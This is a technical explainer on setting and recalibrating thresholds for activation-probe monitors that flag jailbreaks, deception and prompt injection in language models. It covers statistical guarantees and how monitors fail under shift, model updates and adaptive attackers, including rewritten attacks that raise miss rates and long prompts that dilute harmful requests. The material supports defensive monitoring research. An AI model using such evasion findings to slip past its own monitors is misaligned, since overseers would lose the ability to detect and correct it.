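# Recalibrating internal-state monitors during deployment: adaptive thresholds, sequential tests and what they guarantee

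## What does a monitor's guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

An internal-state monitor computes a score from a neural network's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the network processes an input, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers have built such monitors for language models to catch jailbreaks, deceptive answers and cases where the model follows instructions planted by an attacker. A violation is any input, output or action the operator wants the monitor to catch; everything else is benign.

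An operator can set a monitor's threshold with a statistical guarantee, for example that the monitor will raise an alarm on at most 5% of benign requests. The guarantee holds only while the traffic resembles the data used to set the threshold, and traffic changes as users, attackers and the model change. Recalibration methods adjust the threshold during deployment as new data arrive, or test whether the old one is still valid. These methods mostly give weaker guarantees than the original.

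### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A company that serves a language model to the public may want to screen incoming requests for attempts to get help with serious crimes. It can collect several thousand labelled requests, record the model's activations on each at one middle layer, and train a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that turns activations into a single score. A high score means the activations resemble those of the harmful training examples. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that capturing one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight.

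The company then picks a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign requests that score above it, and the miss rate is the share of violations that do not. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. When violations are rare, the number of alerts people must review depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. Analysts would receive about 500 legitimate emails a day at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 750 at 1.5%.

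Papers on probes usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve, instead of either rate. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item, with ties counting half. It measures only ranking, so any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order leaves it unchanged, and it doesn't show how many benign items score above, say, 0.8. It also averages over all benign items, whereas the performance of a monitor that must keep its false-alarm rate low depends on how violations compare with the few highest-scoring benign items. Suppose every violation scores above 92% of benign requests and below the remaining 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less catches no violations.

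Something close to this happened in one of Gao's experiments. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the output of a tool that an AI agent uses. A probe used the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, taken just after the agent had read the planted text, to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. One version of the probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but at the threshold set to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack.

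The two measures can move in opposite directions. On predicting whether a language model would refuse a request, Gao retrained the probe specifically to perform well at low false-alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while detection at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the measured false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results by then and labels the comparison exploratory, but it is still a valid counterexample.

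### Certifying a threshold from benign scores

Suppose a threshold is set by scoring some labelled benign requests and choosing the lowest value that at most 5% of them exceed. The true false-alarm rate will be above 5% about half the time, because the threshold is set exactly at the estimated limit and a sample estimate can err in either direction. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method on 1,000 data sets drawn from two overlapping normal distributions, and the true rate was above 5% in about half of them. Cross-validation, which estimates the rate on several held-out portions of the data in turn, did no better.

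A safer rule leaves a margin, and order statistics give its exact size. The company sets aside a calibration set of m benign requests that it did not use in training, drawn independently from the same traffic that the monitor will face. It sorts their scores from largest to smallest and calls the r-th largest T_r. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a new score strictly exceeds T_r. The quantity of interest is q, the true probability that a new benign request scores above T_r.

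The value of q is unknown because the distribution of benign scores is unknown, but the distribution of q over possible calibration sets is known exactly. For each calibration score, some share of all benign traffic scores above it. If scores are continuous, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the probe and the traffic. The r-th largest score corresponds to the r-th smallest of m uniform numbers, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1 and mean r/(m + 1). The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that q lies below the 95% quantile of this distribution. It then uses the largest r whose quantile is still within the budget.

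The budget α is the false-alarm rate the company will tolerate, and δ is the maximum probability that an unlucky calibration set produces a threshold whose true false-alarm rate, q, exceeds α. The certificate guarantees that q ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

Counting gives the same result and makes the minimum sample size easy to see. The true rate q exceeds α exactly when fewer than r of the m calibration scores fell in the top α share of benign traffic. The number that fall there is binomial, so

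P(q > α) = Σ C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1.

Tong and colleagues derived the threshold rule in this form for any classifier that outputs a score. The most cautious finite threshold is the largest calibration score, r = 1. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^m, the probability that all m benign scores missed the top α share. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

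m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = δ = 5% the right-hand side is 58.4, so the company needs 59 benign requests. Keeping δ at 5%, a budget of 1% takes 299, and a budget of 0.1% takes 2,995. Loosening the confidence helps much less than loosening the budget: α = 5% with δ = 10% needs 45, and α = 10% with δ = 5% needs only 29. (Tong and colleagues print these last two figures the wrong way round.)

With fewer calibration units than the minimum, no calibration score can serve as a certified threshold, and the monitor has to stay off. This happened when Gao used ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of browser agents, with only 23 independent benign units available for calibration. The procedure set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

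Reaching the minimum bounds the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate, because the calculation uses no violations. To certify the miss rate instead, a company could run the same procedure with the roles of benign requests and violations exchanged, but it would need 59 independent violations, which are much harder to collect.

### The average-case bound of split conformal prediction

Much of the literature on monitors relies on a different and weaker bound, which comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that set a threshold from ranked calibration scores. These methods usually output a set of labels for each item and guarantee coverage, meaning that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the split version, which fits the score function on one part of the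 data, ranks the scores of the other part, and takes the threshold from that ranking.

Calibrating a monitor to control false alarms requires only benign scores, as in Bista and colleagues' work on phishing filters. For each new item, the monitor counts the calibration scores at least as high as the item's own, adds one, and divides by m + 1. It raises an alarm if the result is at most α. This is equivalent to using the r-th largest calibration score as the threshold, where r is α(m + 1) rounded down.

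Suppose the new item is benign and exchangeable with the calibration items, meaning that swapping it with any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Then its score is equally likely to hold each of the m + 1 ranks, so the chance that it lands in the top r is r/(m + 1), which is at most α. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent draws, so exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence.

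It also takes less data. With m benign requests, a finite threshold needs only m + 1 ≥ 1/α, which means 19 requests at 5% and 99 at 1%. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that, for the same test, the rates one can certify come in steps of 1/(m + 1), so the smallest nonzero rate is 1/(m + 1).

The bound guarantees nothing about the particular threshold in use, because it averages over calibration sets as well as new items. It describes the mean of the Beta distribution and ignores its spread. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an example with 30 calibration scores and 90% coverage, which for a monitor means a target false-alarm rate of 10%. Even though the average-case guarantee holds, the true rate is 15% or more in about 15% of calibration draws, and 20% or more in about 4%.

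The table compares the two rules at a 5% budget for the four calibration set sizes in Gao's experiments. The ranks in the second column are Gao's, and the last two columns follow from the formulas above.

| Benign calibration units | Certified threshold (δ = 5%) | Split conformal threshold | Chance that the true rate of the split conformal threshold exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | none | largest score | 31% |
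| 69 | largest score | 3rd largest | 32% |
| 100 | 2nd largest | 5th largest | 44% |
| 372 | 12th largest | 18th largest | 41% |

The right bound depends on how often the operator calibrates. If the operator sets a fresh threshold every day, lucky and unlucky draws cancel out, and the average describes the year fairly. A company that keeps one threshold for six months depends on a single draw, so the exact Beta quantile is worth using. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) gives a version that adds a margin of √(log(1/δ)/(2m)) to α. With 100 scores and δ = 5%, that margin is 12 percentage points, which is far too large for a 5% budget.

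Neither rule improves the probe. Bista and colleagues calibrated email filters that scored text by prompting a language model, without access to its activations, and aimed for false alarms on 1% of legitimate mail. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, a threshold tuned on validation data gave a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. Conformal calibration reduced that to 0.8% but also lowered detection from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, detection fell further, from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o returned only ten distinct scores, so many emails tied, and the nearest valid threshold was far above the one that the 1% target would otherwise have allowed. The bound still holds when scores tie, because tied items count against an alarm, but it can become very conservative.

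### What counts as one unit

So far we have treated each request as one chance for a false alarm. But a user may send ten requests in a conversation, and an agent may take dozens of steps on one task, with the monitor scoring every step. If a single alarm stops the task or calls in a reviewer, the false-alarm rate that matters is the rate per task.

The false-alarm rates per step and per task can differ greatly. If a benign task contains n independent opportunities for an alarm, each with probability p, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Gao calculates that at p = 5% this is 22.6% for five opportunities, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. Real steps within a task are seldom independent. Without any assumption about dependence, we know only that the rate per task lies between p and np. More data per step will not narrow this range, because false alarms need to be counted by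 task.

The remedy is to choose the unit first and calibrate on it. The company uses the highest score in each benign conversation as a calibration score and proceeds as before. Bounding how often these maxima exceed the threshold also bounds how often benign conversations contain any alarm. Gao did this with AgentDojo, where one unit was a security case with ten attempts. This partly explains how a probe with a high AUROC over single attempts could catch nothing, since its threshold had to exceed the highest score among up to ten harmless attempts. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does the same for robots, taking the maximum probe score over each successful episode so that the false-alarm bound covers the whole episode.

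This increases the amount of calibration data needed. A conversation of ten requests contributes one score to the calibration set instead of ten, so the minimum of 59 scores now requires 59 benign conversations.

### Two probe systems with calibrated thresholds

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, built an early-warning system that acts before the model generates any text. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18 of 32, and trained linear probes to predict whether the model would refuse, break a required output format, or give a low-confidence answer. If a probe's confidence is high enough, the system returns the prediction and skips generation. Otherwise, it lets the model generate its output.

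The share of the data on which the probes made a prediction varied widely. For refusal, they made predictions on over 15% of one set of unanswerable and answerable questions, 44% of another, and 83% of a set of malicious and harmless prompts, and these predictions were right more than 90% of the time. For low-confidence answers, the share was only around 4%. The probes were barely better than chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

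The threshold Ashok and May used does not quite guarantee the provable error bound they claim for their method, which they present as conformal. They took the lowest confidence level at which at least 90% of predictions on validation data were correct, with no correction for sample size. In Tong and colleagues' simulation, this kind of rule exceeded its error limit half the time. The conformal theorem also averages over all items, including those on which the probe defers, whereas the user of an early warning cares about errors among the warnings issued. Predictions about a required JSON format were right only 84% of the time on the worst data set, against a target of 90%.

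An accurate monitor can still warn too late. Ashok and May's probes avoid this problem because they read only the prompt, so any warning comes before the model starts its output. Probes that read the output as it appears may not warn in time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found this with probes meant to predict when a model would fall into repetitive loops. On a Mistral model, they detected 99% of the failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had begun.

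*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a cascade with a sounder guarantee. A probe that needs little compute scores every request, and an expert that needs much more, here a 27-billion-parameter language model, also scores some of them. A second probe uses the same activations to estimate how much more probability the expert would give the correct label than the first probe does, and the system calls the expert when this estimate exceeds a threshold λ. The operator can ask for a bound on either the share of requests that go to the expert or the error rate of the whole cascade.

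The cascade's accuracy may both rise and fall as λ increases, so picking a rank from a sorted list doesn't work. Pona and colleagues instead use Learn-then-Test, which treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to refute.

1. Fix a list of candidate values of λ and an order in which to test them, using data separate from the calibration set.
2. For the first candidate, assume that its true error rate is above α. Compute the probability of seeing as few errors as the calibration set shows if the rate were exactly α.
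3. If that probability is at most δ, certify the candidate and go on to the next. Otherwise stop.
4. Among the certified candidates, choose the one that does best on the other objective, such as the fewest expert calls.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order prevents the extra false positives that usually come from testing many candidates. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. When the calibration set of n items shows no errors, the probability in step 2 is (1 − α)^n, so at α = δ = 5% the set again needs at least 59 items.

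Pona and colleagues tested the error bound on 500 random splits of their data, asking for at least 80% accuracy with an allowed failure rate of δ = 10%. The certified thresholds fell short of that accuracy in 5.6% of trials, against 43.6% for a rule that accepted, without a statistical test, any candidate whose observed error met the target. In 34% of trials the procedure certified nothing and returned no policy. Counting only the trials that returned one, the failure rate is about 8.5%, still under the 10% allowed. The returned policies sent 45.2% of requests to the expert on average, against 20.8% for the rule without the test. The data sets held violations and benign requests in roughly equal numbers, so the 80% applies to that mixture and would mean little for traffic in which one request in a thousand is a violation.

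### The assumptions

All of these certificates require a fixed score function. The operator must choose the probe, the layer and any rescaling before looking at the calibration scores. Trying five probes on the calibration set and keeping the best one invalidates the certificate. The monitored model is also part of the score function, since retraining it changes the activations that the probe reads. Bista and colleagues therefore prescribe training and validating the scorer, freezing it, calibrating on separate benign data, and then deploying, in that order. After any update to the scorer, the operator has to freeze the new version and recalibrate on fresh data.

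The high-probability bound also requires the units to be independent. Sixty requests written from one template are closer to one observation than to sixty. Exchangeability is enough for the average-case bound of split conformal prediction, but Gao notes that it is not enough for a confident statement about the true rate of one particular threshold.

The guarantee also assumes that deployment data come from the same distribution as calibration data. Bista and colleagues show that if the benign distributions differ by ε in total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event), the average-case bound loosens from α to α + ε. With a false-alarm budget of 1%, a shift of two percentage points raises the bound to 3%. An increase in one kind of task is enough to raise the false-alarm rate if false alarms are concentrated in that task. Such a shift can't be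 detected from a certificate computed on old data, even a correct one. For example, one of Gao's AgentDojo thresholds, certified for a 10% budget, produced false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%.

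## What makes the guarantee fail after deployment?

The certified limit on q, the true false-alarm rate, depends on the distribution of benign items, X, and on the score function, s. Both can change after the operator has set the threshold. Four kinds of change can push q above its limit:

- New kinds of input change the distribution of X, so calibration and deployment items no longer come from the same distribution.
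- An update to the monitored model changes s, because the probe now reads different activations.
- A change in numerical execution, such as a different batch size, also changes s, usually by no more than rounding error.
- Users who adapt to the monitor choose their next input in light of its past decisions, so earlier data are not exchangeable with what they send next.

All four can also raise the miss rate.

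### New kinds of input

Gao's AgentDojo threshold had a correctly computed certificate but still failed on new tasks, producing 18.7% false alarms against a 10% budget. Gao calibrated on 100 benign cases and tested on 75, with no user task appearing in both sets. The procedure set the threshold at the fifth-highest calibration score, which should have kept the true false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. A monitor using only the visible text and one combining text with activations did no better, at 20.0% each. Because the text-only monitor also failed, the cause is probably in the tasks rather than anything specific to activations.

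The excess of false alarms is unlikely to be bad luck. If all the cases were independent draws from one distribution, 14 or more false alarms among 75 would have a 0.17% chance of occurring, even allowing for an unlucky calibration set. But AgentDojo builds many cases from the same user task, so some of the excess may come from dependence between cases rather than from a distribution shift.

A different monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had the AUROC of 0.92 and caught none of the 38 attacked cases at the 5% budget. At the 10% budget it caught 4. It raised no false alarms on the test cases at either budget. Gao had set a minimum of 40 attacked cases before the test and so labels these detection results insufficiently supported. Zero out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The experiment also covers only one kind of attack, four groups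 of tasks and one 7-billion-parameter model, and the results depend heavily on the choice of ten attempts as the unit. When Gao recalibrated for single attempts, the combined monitor's detection at the 10% budget ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which of the ten attempts counted.

A change in input length can do more damage than a change of task. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used short prompts to train probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For the long test prompts, they surrounded a request with code from public repositories, and the benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They chose each threshold, without certifying it, to minimise a weighted error on validation data in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as misses.

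| Probe | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Misses, short | Misses, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Sum of 20 maxima over tokens (MultiMax) | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
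| Attention-weighted mean, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

The errors go in opposite directions because averages and maximums respond differently to long prompts. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes a plain average. It can change the maximum, but taking the maximum also gives a benign prompt 900,000 chances to produce one high value, much as an agent with many steps has many chances to trigger a false alarm. Averaging within short windows before taking the maximum avoided most of both problems. So did training on long prompts, at 22 times the training cost.

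None of this would show up in a calibration set of short prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) raises the same concern about jailbreak detectors that read activations, because operators tend to calibrate them on curated benign prompts, which can differ substantially from what real users send.

An operator can require a stricter certificate and leave the monitor off if the calibration data don't support it. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* tested this on simulated robots. Its probe uses the activations of the model controlling the robot to predict whether the robot will fail its task. Across 14 runs, the study compared three ways of setting the threshold. Learn-then-Test, the hypothesis-testing procedure that Pona and colleagues used for their cascade, had to certify both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures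 detected before they happened. The other two, both conformal, bounded only the false-alarm rate. One compared each episode's highest score with a fixed threshold, and the other used a threshold that varied over the episode.

Learn-then-Test could not certify a threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the false-alarm target. When it did certify one, the false-alarm and detection targets both held in every run on new episodes of familiar tasks. On tasks absent from training and calibration, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of the certified runs and the detection target in 57–90%. The conformal rules met their false-alarm targets in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones.

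This comparison favours Learn-then-Test in one respect, because its percentages exclude the runs in which it abstained, and those may have been the hardest. No theorem guarantees Learn-then-Test's advantage on unfamiliar tasks either. Its high-probability bound forces a more cautious threshold, and the extra margin absorbs some of the shift. The conformal results on familiar tasks don't contradict the conformal guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets. The study presents the percentages as trends rather than precise rates because it had so few runs.

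### Updates to the monitored model

Operators update models after release, often without retraining the monitor. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights, which the operator can keep separate or merge into the original weights. QLoRA trains these extra weights on top of a quantized model.

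Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them, unchanged, to updated versions of both models. Each probe had one of four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal information, or distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The twelve updates were five forms of quantization, three LoRA adapters, the same three merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter. Duan tested five probes for each task at each of six layers. Some quantized versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 combinations of probe and updated model.

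Quantization lowered AUROC only slightly, with a median loss between 0.002 and 0.006 depending on the type. Only 1.9% of the combinations lost 0.05 or more, and none of the 840 fell below 0.70, the level at which Duan counts a probe as unusable. With LoRA, 43% of combinations lost at least 0.05, whether the adapter was separate or merged. With QLoRA, 54% did. In each of these groups, 13.75% fell below 0.70. Merging made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the operator serves the adapter.

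The share of probes that lost at least 0.05 also varied by type. Across all updates, it was 57% for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the safe and unsafe look-alikes. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal information from text, which may explain part of the difference.

Fine-tuning usually left the information that separates harmful from harmless requests in the activations, but moved it. A linear probe's weights define a direction, and its score measures how far an activation lies along it. If fine-tuning moves the information to another direction, the old probe still scores along the original one. Duan tested this by training new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 of the combinations. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without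 labels by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones.

The quantization results give only limited reassurance about a certified threshold. If quantization raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same while the false-alarm rate at the old threshold went up. Detection at a low false-alarm rate can also drop sharply when AUROC barely changes. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by almost 12 percentage points. The 2,520 combinations also come from two fairly small models and four data sets, one of them synthetic, so they provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would.

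### Numerical execution

Even with the same weights and prompt, a model doesn't always produce exactly the same activations. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. On a GPU, that order depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. The precision of the number format also affects the activations.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on 768 probes in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The tests used batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats, one 32-bit and two 16-bit. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not, so they were not safety monitors.

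Between two runs, only 0.076% of verdicts changed for probes that read the last token of the prompt, compared with 2.8% for probes that read the twentieth generated token. Most of that increase came from differences in the generated text. A rounding error can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the text then continues differently. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing only the batch size made the text diverge by the twentieth token in 25% of examples. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and in only 0.15% where it had not. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

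Rounding noise hardly affects the false-alarm rate. At the twentieth token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, and detection at 1% false alarms moved by at most 0.34 percentage points. The more practical problem is that an auditor who reruns a case may not get the original verdict. An operator can protect the guarantee by computing the calibration scores on the system that serves users. The noise then affects calibration and deployment scores alike, so they remain exchangeable. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive to the noise, because they must make harder distinctions at lower false-alarm rates and production systems use much larger batches than 16.

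When Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in float16, the other 16-bit format, its activations grew too large for the format and most of the stored values became undefined. In standard floating-point arithmetic, checking whether an undefined value exceeds a threshold always returns false. A monitor that makes only this comparison would never raise an alarm on undefined scores, so it needs a separate check for them.

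### Users who adapt to the monitor

The first three changes happen regardless of what the monitor does, but an attacker can learn from a block or a refusal and try again. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of a fixed set of harmful requests. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, an attacker who keeps rewording a request has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting at least one version past the monitor within ten attempts. In practice the attempts aren't independent, since a rewording that works suggests others, but a miss rate measured on a fixed set is still a poor guide to how often a persistent user will get through.

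Kramár and colleagues tested a mild form of adaptation, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made one attempt to rewrite each short attack as a narrative containing the harmful request. Another model checked that the response was still harmful. The miss rate of their selected probe, which used 10-token windows, rose from 8.6% on the original attacks to 42.5% on the rewritten ones. The miss rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the requests from their text, rose from 8.6% to 20.7%, so the weakness isn't confined to probes. An earlier, more complicated version told the attacking model whether each attempt had succeeded and let it refine the prompt, but it did not do significantly better.

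One probe in the same study missed only 3.9% of the rewritten attacks, but it raised false alarms on 44% of the long benign prompts and 70% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Attackers who only reword violations don't invalidate a false-alarm guarantee, because the guarantee applies to benign traffic. Attackers can do more damage when the operator adjusts the threshold in response to feedback, because they can then influence the threshold as well as their own scores.

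### Misplaced thresholds and lost separation

After any of these changes, an operator needs to know whether to move the threshold or replace the score. Suppose benign and violation scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 0 and 3 respectively. A threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms and catches 91% of violations. The table shows two changes that create different problems for the operator.

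| Situation | False alarms at the old threshold | Detection at the old threshold | AUROC | Detection after resetting to 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 5% | 91% | 0.98 | 91% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 26% | 99% | 0.98 | 91% |
| Violations fall from mean 3 to mean 1 | 5% | 26% | 0.76 | 26% |

If all scores rise together, the threshold becomes too low, and raising it by 1 restores the original performance. If only the violations' scores move, towards those of benign items, the false-alarm rate stays exactly on target while the monitor misses most violations. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 91% of violations again would produce false alarms on 64% of benign items. No recalibration method can fix this, because the scores no longer separate violations from benign items well, and moving the threshold only exchanges missed violations for false alarms.

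*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a probe for compliance on 20 domains, applying the probe and threshold from each domain to every other. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in other domains, and 26–31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. Because the probe still ranked items well, setting a new threshold for each domain would fix most of the problem.

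*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that five probes were much worse at separating harmful from harmless requests when the requests were closely matched. AUROC was at least 0.996 on broadly different requests but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 matched pairs, where the original thresholds flagged at least 48 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing new thresholds with labels from matched pairs still left an error rate of 23–33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

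The two problems often occur together. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested fake-news classifiers, which use text rather than activations, on topics absent from training. A logistic regression's F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold, fell from 0.98 to 0.70. Its average precision, which measures ranking across all thresholds, fell from 0.9985 to 0.90. The classifier ranked articles less well, but much of the fall in F1 came from a badly placed threshold and from fake articles being rarer in the new data.

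A single error rate can't show whether a monitor has a badly placed threshold or has lost separation. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks in Kramár and colleagues' study raised no false alarms on long benign prompts, so a lower threshold for long prompts might have recovered some of the misses. We can't tell how many without the full distribution of scores. The AUROC of Duan's stale probes had fallen, so they had lost separation, but the new probes show that the activations still contained most of the signal. Retraining can therefore help in such cases, whereas moving the threshold can't restore separation.

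The operator needs labelled items from the new traffic to find out which problem the monitor has. Items labelled benign are enough to restore a 5% false-alarm rate, but the operator needs labelled violations to check whether the monitor still catches any at that threshold.

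## How does a threshold correct itself from feedback?

An operator with labelled items from new traffic can use them as a fresh calibration set and certify a new threshold. But, as Gao notes, that certificate doesn't cover a sequence of redeployments in which each decision depends on earlier results. The alternative is to move the threshold a little after every labelled outcome. This gives no guarantee about the threshold in use at any moment, but it bounds the average error over the whole stream, however the data change.

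### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the best-known rule of this kind, adaptive conformal inference (ACI). They wrote it for prediction sets. At each step t the method outputs a set of plausible values for an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's stock volatility, and then observes the true value. Split conformal prediction would build every set at the same error level α. ACI uses a working level α_t instead and updates it after each observation:

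α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a fixed step size. An error lowers the working level, which makes the next set larger, while a success raises the level slightly and makes the next set smaller.

For a monitor that should miss a share α of violations, the simplest version moves the threshold t itself. After each labelled violation, t becomes

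t + η(α − miss)

where η is the step size and miss is 1 if the monitor stayed silent and 0 if it raised an alarm. A miss lowers the threshold by η(1 − α), so the monitor becomes more sensitive, and a catch raises it by ηα. With a target of 5%, one miss moves the threshold as far as 19 catches move it back, so the threshold stops drifting only when the monitor misses one violation in twenty.

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) calls this direct version quantile tracking and shows that ACI is the same rule applied to each score's rank among past scores. Ranks lie between 0 and 1 however large the scores are, so ACI needs no limit on the scores. But its working level can drift below 0, where the prediction set contains everything, or above 1, where it contains nothing. A monitor using ranks would flag every item while the level was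 below 0 and no item while it was above 1, until later labels brought the level back into range.

### Two targets, two rules

A company that wants to hold the false-alarm rate at β has to update the threshold using benign items instead. After each item labelled benign, the threshold t becomes t + η(alarm − β), where alarm is 1 if the monitor flagged the item and 0 otherwise. A false alarm raises the threshold by η(1 − β), and a benign item that isn't flagged lowers it by ηβ.

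The two rules generally move the threshold to different values. The first moves it to the value where a share α of violations score at or below it, and the second to the value where a share β of benign items score above it. In the earlier example, with benign scores centred on 0 and violation scores on 3, a threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms and misses 8.8% of violations. Lowering the threshold to 1.36 reduces the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-alarm rate to 8.8%.

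Applying both rules to one threshold doesn't solve this. With small steps, if the company labels equal numbers of violations and benign items, the threshold settles near 1.5 and both error rates are 6.7%. If it labels 99 benign items for every violation, the threshold settles close to 1.64 and the miss rate stays near 9%. A company that needs both limits has to improve the probe or keep two thresholds, one for each rule, and send items that score between them to a reviewer.

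Neither rule can restore lost separation between violation and benign scores. If the violations' mean score falls from 3 to 1, the miss rule still reaches its 5% target, but only by flagging 74% of benign items. The miss rule has a milder problem when the scores are well separated. It keeps raising the threshold until the monitor misses 5% of violations, even if a lower threshold would have caught nearly all of them with hardly any false alarms.

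### Why the average approaches the target

The proof needs only that all scores, and the starting threshold t_1, lie between 0 and 1.

1. The threshold can't go far outside that range. If it is below 0, every violation scores above it, so the monitor catches the next one and the threshold rises. If it is 1 or higher, no score exceeds it, so the monitor misses the next violation and the threshold falls. A step from inside the range overshoots by at most η(1 − α) at the bottom and ηα at the top.
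2. Adding up the updates over K labelled violations gives t_(K+1) = t_1 + η(αK − number of misses). If m is the average miss rate, this rearranges to m − α = (t_1 − t_(K+1)) / (ηK).
3. By the first step, t_1 and t_(K+1) differ by at most 1 + η. Therefore |m − α| ≤ (1 + η) / (ηK).

With η = α = 0.05, the bound is 21/K. The company needs 1,050 labelled violations to guarantee that the average miss rate is within two percentage points of the target, between 3% and 7%. If 1% of requests are violations and reviewers find and label all of them, collecting that many takes 105,000 requests.

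The proof doesn't involve probability, so the bound would hold even if an attacker chose every violation after seeing the current threshold and the company retrained the probe halfway through, as long as the scores stay between 0 and 1 and the labels are correct. Either the attack or the retraining would invalidate a certificate for a fixed threshold. But the bound applies only to an average over labelled violations, so unlabelled violations don't count and misses may cluster just after a shift. DtACI, a later variant that combines several step sizes, tries to limit this clustering.

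The second step is an equality, so the company can calculate its average miss rate directly from how far the threshold has moved. The equality also shows why it helps to start low. If the threshold starts at 0.3, with η = α = 0.05, it can fall by at most 0.3475, so the number of misses can never exceed the 5% allowance by more than 6.95. In that case, 348 labelled violations are enough to guarantee an average miss rate of at most 7%.

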